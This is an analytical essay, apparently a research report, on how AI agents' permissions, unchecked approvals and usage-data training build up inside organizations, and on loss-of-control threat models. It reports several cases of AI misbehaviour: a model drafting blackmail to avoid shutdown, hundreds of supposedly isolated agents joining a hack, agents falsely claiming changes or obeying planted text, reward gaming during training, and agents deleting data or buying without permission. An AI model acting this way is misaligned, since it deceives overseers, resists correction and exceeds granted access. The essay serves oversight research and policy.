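| Model | Earnings per day, first 90 days | Earnings per day, last 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $12.80 | $14.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | $5.69 | $7.67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $5.89 | $2.86 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | −$3.34 | $2.83 |

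Three of the four models earned more at the end, but that doesn't prove they had learned. A business with more cash and stock can earn more even if its manager hasn't improved, and the researchers did not run a version in which the agent lost its experience partway through. At each decision the agent saw only the current state of the business and summaries of at most eight recent events, so it had no notes from months earlier to consult.

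Doubao's runs most resemble ordinary learning. It repeatedly tried to stock products that didn't fit the machine's small slots. In three of five runs, it later found products that fit, and the business recovered. The other two runs ended in bankruptcy. Kimi started with a routine that worked, but then began to wait more and restock less, and its earnings fell.

### A long exam without a control group

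The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* look the most like a job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks in fields such as finance, engineering and healthcare. Each task has five levels, and later levels build on earlier ones. In one task, an engineer's agent first lists the bug fixes missing from an old chip design, and later adapts and tests some of them and writes a notice for customers. The agent works through all 120 tasks in a fixed order and can keep its notes throughout.

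The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.67 percent of the levels when it could revise each failed submission once after feedback. It completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Across the 17 combinations of model and harness tested, the median gain from revising was 5.3 points, but this gain combines what an agent learns from feedback with the benefit of a second try.

Opus passed the first level of 103 tasks but the fifth level of only 28. An agent can attempt a level only after passing the previous one, so the number of passes can never rise, and the drop is not evidence that agents get worse with experience. Opus passed 86 percent of the tasks it attempted at the first level, 66 percent at the second, 69 percent at the third, 85 percent at the fourth and 70 percent at the fifth. These rates don't fall steadily, but they are not evidence of learning either, because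 the later levels have stricter requirements and the tasks that reach them are the ones that suited Opus best.

An agent passes a level only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items. An agent that met each item 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 44 percent of levels with 27 items. An agent can therefore complete fewer than half the levels even when most of its work is correct.

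The benchmark cannot yet separate learning from general ability, because every system kept its notes between tasks. Its designers point out that separating the two would require a matching run that resets the agent's memory before each task.

### How long these deployments last

Researchers often describe these tests as long, but most provide less experience than a new employee gets in the first week.

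| Test | Most experience an agent can draw on | Comparison without that experience? | Effect of more experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Two short household tasks in the main test | Yes | Levels off after one task |
| AhaBench, puzzles | Six stories | Yes | Not measured |
| Qin and colleagues | Two to four earlier tasks of 30 minutes each | Yes | Larger head start on some tasks, little change in final results |
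| Cheng, Du and colleagues | Twelve rounds of program repair | Yes | Grows with new kinds of task, but no stored lesson improves under the strict test |
| AhaBench, vending business | A simulated year, with at most eight recent events in view | No | Earnings rise for three models and fall for one |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | 120 tasks, over about 15 to 102 hours of work | No | Unknown |

At 40 hours a week, 102 hours is about two and a half weeks of work for a person. An agent can do more in an hour than a person, so the comparison understates how much work the agents did. But working faster doesn't help an agent learn some things sooner, such as how a supplier behaves at the end of the financial year.

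The tests with a proper control are the shortest, and the two that cover the most work have no control. To find out whether a year of notes helps more than a month of notes, a researcher would have to give the same tasks to an agent with its full memory, a copy with only the first month's notes, and a copy with no notes. The valve manufacturer could do this with a few hundred old invoice queries if it removed any notes that revealed the answers.

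## How access, data and reliance build up inside an organization

An agent can become more capable over a long deployment even if it keeps no notes, because the organization around it changes. Over a year, the valve manufacturer might connect its agent to more systems, check fewer of its corrections, and move the clerks who used to settle invoices to other work. The model's developer might also use records of the clerks' reactions to train the next version.

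### Permissions that outlast the task

Suppose the agent finds 31 orders with an outdated price, and an administrator gives it write permission to correct them. Once the agent has finished, nobody has much reason to take the permission away. People complain when a missing permission stops their work, but an unneeded one causes no trouble until somebody misuses it. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) calls the gradual build-up of unneeded permissions *privilege creep* and attributes it to permissions being easier to grant than to revoke, especially when people change roles. In one of its examples, an attacker got into Microsoft through an old test account that had accumulated elevated privileges.

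The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that when agents keep their state between tasks, a permission can last long after the consent behind it has lapsed, and usually no mechanism detects this. An agent whose permissions reset after every task avoids this problem.

*CreepScope* (2026) proposes measuring excess access by counting one unit for each unnecessary permission at each step of a task. Suppose an agent can read records, change orders and export the customer list throughout a ten-step task. It needs to read records at every step and to change an order only at step 4, and it never needs to export the list. The permission to change orders then adds three units before step 4 and six after it, and the export permission adds ten, for a total of 19. The six units after step 4 are privilege creep in the strict sense, because the agent once needed that permission and no longer does. Permissions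 that remain when the task ends are *residual privilege debt*, and the agent starts its next task with them unless somebody revokes them.

Excess permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a Microsoft analysis which found that accounts on cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The study found that 99.8 percent of the workflows had more permissions than they needed. But both figures describe a single point in time, so they don't show whether the excess built up or was there from the start.

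Phone apps provide better evidence that access grows over time. Over the 20 months to June 2016, about 1.7 times as many apps in Google's store added permissions as dropped them, according to *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (2016). The average for the most downloaded apps rose slowly, from 5.1 permissions to 5.5, and some of those apps had probably added features that needed the new permissions.

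In a 2026 survey of IT and security leaders by Delinea, which sells identity security software, 42 percent said their organizations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* adds that some organizations revoke permissions on a schedule, while others wait for an audit or rely on employees to disconnect the tools. An agent that works through an employee's account can also inherit privileges the employee has collected over years.

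Delinea profits if companies worry about this, but governments are concerned too. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five other agencies from the US and four allied countries released guidance on AI agents. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports that the guidance warns of "scope creep", in which an agent gains more access rights than its function requires.

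Unneeded permissions matter more when an agent has them than when an employee does. Employees never use most of theirs, which is one reason the permissions persist. But an agent chooses its tools as it works and may choose one more powerful than the job requires. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 models did so in more than 30 percent of cases.

Companies grant permissions by role because nobody could adjust an employee's account for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents make this compromise unnecessary because their tasks arrive as text, so software can work out which permissions a task needs when somebody assigns it. Parkinson and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a related design in which an agent has a small baseline of permissions and receives others temporarily,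 with automatic expiry. Even with this design, frequent requests for extra permissions would prompt the owner to consider a larger baseline, and a series of reasonable additions could still give the agent too much access.

### Fewer checks by experienced users

An agent's permissions can stay the same while people check less of what it does with them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users approve actions one at a time or approve them all automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 sessions.

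Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every step and intervene only when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way.

The increase in automatic approval may also have other causes. New users start with manual approval, so some may have wanted automatic approval all along and taken a while to switch it on. People who distrust the agent may stop using it before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group. The study also covers only users who joined after 19 September 2025, and they typically reached their later sessions months after their first, by which time Anthropic had released better models.

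People may also approve requests because they are tired of reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve.

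Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding project while an agent asked for permission to run commands. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than employees would, because the code was not their own, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative. The decline could reflect fatigue or trust built on 50 harmless requests, but in either case a person who approves almost everything provides little protection.

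Some users turn their approval into a standing permission. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Most of these rules covered a programming language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run nearly anything. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. That growth must slow, because at that rate the share would reach 100 percent within a year.

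A company can also relax approvals for everyone at once. In August 2026 Anthropic made *auto mode* the default on several of its plans. In this mode, a second model reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's customers, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. If Anthropic's figures carry over to ordinary work, auto mode is safer than people approving actions out of habit, but people also see far fewer of the agent's actions.

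### Training on usage data

Every correction that a clerk accepts or rejects is also information about how well the agent works, which a developer can use to train the model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version of the model and collects users' responses, such as whether they keep an edit. Software converts the responses into rewards, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

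Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users at the same time, so changes in users' habits over time cannot explain the differences between them. One version's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, and its users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small, and a single comparison doesn't show whether they keep adding up over hundreds of cycles.

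Cursor had earlier used the method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor reported that after training on which suggestions users accepted, the model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the 28 percent is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

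Usage data can also teach a model the wrong thing. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer's tool calls were invalid, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls never earned a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed the rewards. A similar problem could arise at the valve manufacturer if clerks accepted corrections without reading them. Their approval would count as success, and the next version of the model would be trained to repeat the mistakes they had missed.

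Retraining changes the weights, so it improves the model's base capability for every organization that uses it. A clerk's feedback at one manufacturer could improve the agent at a competitor, without making the agent harder for the first manufacturer to replace. This would change if the developer trained a separate version for each customer. Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organizations, which would make part of the gain useful only to the organization concerned.

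### Work reorganized around the agent

Employees can make an agent more useful by changing how they work. The valve manufacturer might require its salespeople to enter verbal promises in the contract system, where the agent will find them. Anthropic's research on business use of AI found that companies need to curate good contextual data before AI can handle more complex work, according to Dataconomy. Better records also help people and other models. Better records make it easier to replace one agent with another, but may make a company less willing to work without any agent.

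Faster work at one stage can also put pressure on the next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of it. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on that part and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose writing code takes 60 percent of a project and review takes 40 percent. If an agent writes the code ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 2.2 times as fast, and review now takes 87 percent of the project's time. A manager who wants more speed has a strong reason to let an agent do the review as well.

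Anthropic describes customers who have organized work around its agent. Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight, and its staff review the results in the morning. These are a vendor's success stories, but they show how a work schedule can come to depend on an agent.

Heavy use is much easier to measure than dependence. Anthropic found that Claude Code users use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week, and that the share of GitHub projects with activity from coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Someone who uses an agent for 20 hours a week may still be able to do the work without it.

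A company could measure its dependence on an agent by switching it off for a few days. Suppose the manufacturer's clerks settled 40 invoice queries a day before the agent arrived, and the office now settles 70. If output falls to 40 without the agent, the company has lost only what the agent added. If it falls to 30, the extra drop of ten is due to dependence, because the clerks have lost practice or the company has moved some clerks elsewhere. No study described here includes such a test over a long deployment, so the evidence that organizations come to depend on agents is much weaker than the evidence that they use them more.

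### Separating the model from the deployment

Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent settles 40 percent of invoice queries in its first month and 80 percent a year later. By then, the manufacturer will probably have replaced the agent's model at least once, and the deployment will have gained a year of permissions, records and working habits. The new model may account for all, some or none of the improvement. To find out, the manufacturer has to test the old and new models in both the original deployment and the established one.

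| | New deployment | Established deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 60% | 80% |

The new model alone adds 20 points, and a year of deployment alone adds 10. If these effects were additive, the new model in the established deployment would score 70 percent. It scores 80 percent, so the *interaction* between model and deployment adds another 10 points. The new model might, for example, make better use of records that the old one could open but often misread.

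The year of deployment adds 10 points with the old model and 20 with the new one. Because of this interaction, we can't give each cause a fixed share of the 40 points. An interaction can also be negative. For example, the new model may do worse with instructions that the company wrote to prevent mistakes only the old model made.

The company can fill in most of the table with old invoice queries. It would test each model on them twice, once with a copy of the records and permissions from the first month and once with a copy of the current ones, after removing any notes that reveal the answers. It can't copy the clerks' habits and trust, but if it has several offices, it could switch half of them to the new model first and compare them with the others. Training on usage data also needs care, because it happens during deployment but its effects move with the model.

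Without such a test, a gradual increase doesn't rule out an effect of new models. Users switch to a new model at different times and need time to discover what it can do, so a better model could produce a smooth curve. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the top 0.1 percent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic points out that the increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks played a part, but better models could also have contributed.

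From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models, better tools and more relaxed users could each have contributed.

### Anthropic's 26 percent

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" at AL4, which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. None of the work measured reached AL5.

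These figures fill only two of the table's four cells: the old model in the company as it was in February, and newer models in the company as it was in August. Between those months, Anthropic released several stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 in July. By August, auto mode was also the default for Anthropic's staff, and about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. The index cannot separate the effect of the models from the effect of the permissions, tools and habits around them.

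This is especially difficult because "leads" is defined partly by what people do. If a researcher gives Claude a one-line instruction for work that used to come with close direction, the work can move from AL3 to AL4 even though the model is the same.

The share can also grow without agents taking over work from people. Suppose Claude leads 1 of 100 equal units of work in February. If Anthropic adds 34 new units by August and Claude leads all of them, it leads 35 of 134, or 26 percent, while staff do as much as before. The unit counts are illustrative, but 30,000 agents could well have added a lot of work that nobody would have done otherwise.

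The index has a better basis than some earlier evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the case Anthropic made about its AI research in a February risk report and concluded that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. The new index is based on work records, including Slack messages, but it is still Anthropic's own account. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

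Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. The evaluators could help separate the effect of access from that of newer models by giving February's model the permissions, tools and records of August. If it led 3 percent of the work, most of the increase since February would depend on the newer models. If it led 15 percent, more than half of the increase would have been possible without them.

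### What reverses the build-up

The number of unneeded permissions an agent builds up depends on how quickly the company removes them. If the agent gains *g* a month and the company removes a fraction *d* of the existing ones each month, the total approaches *g*/*d*. With six new permissions a month and 10 percent removed, the total levels off at 60 and gets halfway there in about seven months. If a stricter review removes half of them each month, it levels off at 12. The total grows without limit only if the company removes none.

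Records lose value as they age. When the manufacturer signs a new contract with its valve supplier, the old one stays in the archive, where the agent may find it first. Agents often fail to notice that a document is out of date, as they did in the Era by Eon tests. An archive that grows for years can therefore make an agent less reliable unless somebody marks or removes outdated documents.

Help Net Security reports that some organizations need additional time to end an agent's session after they revoke its credentials, and the agent may keep working until then. Some permissions also return after being suspended, as in Claude Code's auto mode, which ignores the broadest rules users have written but leaves them in the settings file. Those rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

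If the manufacturer switches to another developer's model, it can keep its records and permissions, but its staff have to learn what the new model gets wrong. An update can also change how a familiar agent behaves. Cursor runs tests before each release to catch versions that have become worse, but a customer's routines may depend on behaviour that no test covers.

Staff turnover can weaken trust in an agent while making the company more dependent on it. New employees have less experience with the agent and may check more of its work. The longest stretches of work in Claude Code became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, and Anthropic suggests that one reason was an influx of new users, which doubled the user base in about a month. But when an experienced clerk leaves the manufacturer, it loses someone who knew how to settle invoices without the agent.

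Mistakes can reduce trust much faster. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant data access after an agent had made a mistake. After one wrong payment, the manufacturer might again require approval for every transfer. It could change that setting the same day, but finding and training enough clerks to check the transfers properly would take much longer.

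## What the gains imply about a misaligned system

Even if the agent made a wrong payment only because it misread a contract, the valve manufacturer could spend months training clerks to check transfers again. A *misaligned* agent, one that pursues goals its developer or user did not intend, could do far more damage with the same records and authority to pay, and with clerks who have stopped checking. This suggests an argument that a system could become dangerous by gaining access and authority that people no longer check.

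1. What a system can do depends on its access as well as its model.
2. Organizations grant access because it is useful.
3. Grants build up, and withdrawing them is costly.
4. Tests of the base model don't measure what the system can do with this access.
5. A misaligned system's potential to seize or keep control could therefore rise with no new model and no visible hostile act.

The conclusion is only about potential. It doesn't imply that any system is misaligned, or that a misaligned one would use its position.

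A misaligned system would have to act to seize control, for example by misusing its authority to make payments, but it may not have to do anything to keep control if the company no longer has staff who could take over the work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a related distinction from the International AI Safety Report. In passive loss of control, people delegate decisions out of trust or competitive pressure until they can no longer oversee those decisions. In active loss of control, the system works against its overseers. The argument above combines the two, because access builds up passively and a misaligned system could then use it against its overseers.

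### Narrow gains and general power

The gains from access are mostly narrow. An archive helps an agent answer questions about that archive, and a chemistry simulator helps with chemistry. An agent that settles 80 percent of invoice queries has no obvious way to control anything outside the accounts department, and gains on a hundred such tasks would not give it general power.

Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by severity. A *deviation* does limited harm, and people can easily contain it. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. Of the twelve concrete scenarios they plotted from the literature, eight were bounded and four were strict.

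They also describe two real deviations. One AI system deleted a database after its users had told it not to change the code. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without asking when the user had only wanted to find the cheapest option. If a misaligned agent emptied the manufacturer's bank account, that would probably be a deviation too, even though it might put the company out of business.

Some kinds of access are more general than others. An agent can spend money on many things, and a credential may give it access to further systems. In an example from Stix and colleagues, an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate computing resources to itself or extend its own privileges. For a misaligned system, a few grants of this kind matter more than a large gain in accuracy on invoices. Combinations of access also matter, such as the power to both change an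 order and pay for it.

The same permission can also be more dangerous in one setting than in another. In a military, an AI system that transcribes old documents poses a very different risk from one that helps select targets. Stix and colleagues list critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as settings where a fault could have severe consequences. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, so an AI system has a large role in at least one of these settings.

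People can also lose control of something to an AI system that lacks general power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the danger as people losing control of existing systems that AI has entered, rather than of the AI itself. In this sense, the manufacturer could lose control of its purchasing to an agent that has no influence anywhere else. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that measured gains add up to general power, but it doesn't rule out an agent gaining control of the part of an organization where it works.

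### Access that a system has to earn

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing, but they don't think power has to grow with them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They would rather limit an AI system's power than concentrate on giving it safe goals. They argue that people who fear superintelligence concentrate on goals because they doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from acquiring power.

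They therefore agree that what a system can do depends on its access, and treat this as a reason for optimism. Their remedies include giving each system only the access its task needs, auditing it, making its actions reversible and installing circuit breakers, which stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. They don't want a person to approve every action, because in most settings they expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose out to a less careful competitor. Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, supports the first prediction.

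They also question whether organizations grant access merely because it is useful. A system normally has to do less important work well before anyone trusts it with more important work. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible takes the instruction literally and breaks traffic laws or steals. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important.

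This is a good reason to expect companies to catch crude faults early, but it is less reassuring if good conduct in one job is poor evidence of good conduct in the next. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tested 19 models on 41 office tasks, three times each. The agents could use every operation of ten simulated products, including Salesforce and Slack. Software between the agents and the products let the agents read everything but blocked and recorded every attempted change.

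Most tasks are ordinary requests with a feature that might lead an agent to misbehave. For example, a customer asks about an account, and a confidential risk score appears next to the answer. Other tasks look the same but are legitimate, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything. Code flagged possible violations, and a person reviewed every flagged run.

Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40 percent) contained a violation. The four best models had rates between 22 and 24 percent, and the worst, Kimi K3, had 55 percent. But models that did well at one kind of work often did badly at another:

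| Model | Violations, all tasks | Violations, refunds and orders | Violations, confidential fields and planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 of 120 runs | 12 of 18 | 3 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 of 123 runs | 0 of 18 | 12 of 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 123 runs | 0 of 18 | 21 of 36 |

A manager who tried GPT-6 Astra on refunds would have seen no mistakes. If the manager had then used it for account management, it might have mishandled confidential information in a sizeable share of difficult cases. Claude Opus 5.5 would have shown the reverse pattern. Each category has only a few tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast is too large to dismiss.

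The researchers filled the tasks with traps, so the overall rate of 40 percent is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in real offices. The standard instructions also didn't mention safety or who may receive which data. The rates depend on grading too. After a first version of the results, Sadon and colleagues wrote rules for borderline cases. Under these rules, 33 more runs counted as violations, and the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 17 to 22 percent.

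A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass every early test, however many kinds of work the tests covered. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider it an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, and better AI also helps them detect deception. Whether earned access is a sufficient safeguard depends largely on whether detection keeps up.

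### Many agents with the same model

No single agent in a large company has access to everything. One may read contracts while another pays bills, and competing companies have their own agents. Companies have long divided access this way to guard against fraud by employees, and it works because two employees are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way at the same time.

Two agents that run on the same model may not fail independently. Suppose a fraud requires both the agent that changes orders and the agent that pays, and each has a 1 percent chance of a fault that would make it take part. If the faults are independent, the chance that both agents have one is 1 in 10,000. If both faults come from the shared weights, the chance is close to 1 in 100. In the shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs ran, the agents acting as manager and chief executive used the same model and tended to make similar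 mistakes.

An incident in July 2026 is stronger evidence that separate agents can act together. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scoring them, and METR did not conclude that they wanted power. Because the evaluation was itself about hacking, the incident is weaker evidence about agents that do other work, such as processing invoices. But it does show that agents can coordinate even when they are meant to be isolated.

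Using different models for different jobs would make shared faults less likely, but all 19 models in the enterprise benchmark made some of the same kinds of mistakes. Dividing access among companies helps only while the companies remain separate. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data. They consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents and want policy to prevent it.

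### Taking access back

The manufacturer can cancel the agent's payment rights in an afternoon, which makes this danger easier to remove than one in the model's weights. Copied data, completed payments and staff habits are harder to reverse. Even an organization that could withdraw everything it had given the agent would need a reason to do so, and an agent with a good record doesn't provide one. The organization is also likely to hesitate longer if it depends heavily on the agent.

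Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to overcome initial caution. They predict that society will eventually enter a *state of vulnerability*, in which an advanced system has, or could obtain, enough access and capability to cause bounded or strict loss of control once something triggers it. People could create this state by granting a system too much access, or a future system could create it by getting around its limits.

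The two possible triggers are misalignment and *pure malfunction*, a fault in a system that has no wrong goal. For example, when users asked GPT-2 and GPT-3 about a certain rare string of letters, the models explained an unrelated word. Solving alignment would therefore not remove every trigger, and Stix and colleagues conclude that every deployment in a state of vulnerability is a gamble.

If the chance of an uncontained trigger is *q* each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

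1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 1 percent, this comes to 63 percent over a century and keeps rising toward certainty. But if *q* starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total never rises above about 2 percent. The prediction that society will almost certainly face loss of control therefore depends on safeguards not improving fast enough, and Stix and colleagues don't estimate how fast safeguards will improve. They do recommend testing, monitoring and emergency plans to keep the danger from materializing, and these measures would lower *q*.

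The manufacturer could have clerks settle some invoices themselves every week, so that it would lose little by switching the agent off when in doubt.

### Tests that include the tools

A developer that tests only the base model will miss what access adds, but it can also test the model with tools and records. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models this way, as email agents in fictional companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the models would normally refuse harmful requests, but sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when they could not otherwise meet their goals.

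According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 learned in one scenario that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless the manager stopped the shutdown. Without access to the company's email, the same model would have had no secret to use against anyone. The case illustrates how private information can increase a model's ability to harm people as well as its usefulness to an employer.

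Anthropic's tests don't show how often this would happen at work. The companies were fictional, and Anthropic stressed that it had designed the tests to force the models to act in certain ways. The models are also more than a year old.

The enterprise benchmark is a broader test of models with access, and its results are less dramatic. Few of the violations suggest that a model had a goal of its own. In 290 runs the model made a false claim, most often that it had made a change the software had refused. In 10 of the 57 runs of one task, the model told a clinic that a patient's allergy record was up to date when it was not. The model broke a policy it had read in only 13 runs, and in almost all of those it tried to delete records that the company had to keep.

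In another 266 runs, the agent believed or obeyed text that the researchers had planted in company records. An outsider who can write something the agent reads could therefore exploit the agent's position in the company, even if the agent is well-meaning. For the manufacturer, this may be a more immediate concern than misalignment.

Testing a model without tools can also give a wrong idea of how it will behave. Khoo and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 which found that agents are more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models they are built on. This supports the view that developers should test the model with its tools and data connected, but a simulation can't easily reproduce the trust of clerks who have worked with an agent for a year. A test also covers only the access the agent has at the time. Stix and colleagues recommend reassessing at regular intervals and whenever the risk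 changes, which for a busy deployment could mean after every important grant of access.

Even good tests have so far provided only weak evidence about loss of control. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape human control, such as strategic deception. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it and would generalize to real deployments. They found loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the outcome.

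No study did well on generalization. Strategic deception had the most evidence, from seven assessments, but the reviewers could not rule out that artificial prompts had produced much of it. The two studies of autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself without help, reached opposite conclusions. The review favored influential studies, which probably made the evidence look stronger than it is. On the other hand, it covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues note that realistically testing the most dangerous properties might be irresponsible. They also excluded passive loss of control, so their conclusions don't cover the gradual build-up of access.

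### Logs that somebody has to read

An agent inside a company is watched more closely than a person is. The harness can record every tool call, and administrators have a record of every grant of access. A misaligned agent would therefore find it difficult to gain power unnoticed, and the company could withdraw its access as soon as it saw signs of a problem.

The enterprise benchmark supports part of this. Agents' answers often concealed what had gone wrong, but the reviewers could find it in the complete record of the agents' calls. Sadon and colleagues recommend that companies keep such records outside the agent's control and check the system itself whenever an agent reports a change.

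A log helps only if somebody reads it in time and knows what to look for. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, even though there was evidence in the tens of thousands of messages and files the agents had exchanged, which METR later examined.

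Outsiders may learn even less. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the European duty to report incidents has important gaps. It cites two other incidents, including a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal, as examples of the risk that such events go unreported. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has called for mandatory reporting and more insight into how AI companies use their models internally.

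Access also builds up without any hostile act to detect. When an administrator lets the agent correct 31 orders, the log contains an ordinary request and an ordinary approval. Even after a hundred such approvals, a reviewer looking for attacks will find nothing wrong. To see the agent's potential growing, the reviewer would have to regularly add up what it can read, change and pay for. The last step of the argument can therefore fail, but only if reviewers examine the agent's total access as well as its behaviour.

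### Policy on affordances and permissions

The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, recommends reviewing the setting a system works in, its affordances (the means it has of affecting the world) and its permissions. For each affordance, an organization should ask whether the task requires it and what else the system could do with it. The valve agent doesn't need to export the customer list, so the company can remove that function. It does need email, but the company can let it draft messages to suppliers and not send them. Before granting any further permission, the company should weigh the benefit against the loss of human oversight. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, Stix and colleagues would refuse deployment whatever the benefits.

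The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is written for model developers. Its safety and security chapter lists loss of control among four systemic risks that signatories must assess. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers should consider a model's affordances as well as its capabilities and propensities when they identify further risks. They also commit to working out how the risks could arise in real conditions.

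The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a chapter that applies to providers of the most powerful models and not to AI systems built from them. But its signatories recognise that assessments should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", other software into which the model may be integrated. This partly answers the complaint that tests of the base model miss the effects of access. A developer can foresee that customers will connect its model to accounting software and email, but it can hardly foresee which permissions one valve manufacturer will have forgotten to remove a year later. The manufacturer knows or could find out, but the chapter's commitments don't apply to it.

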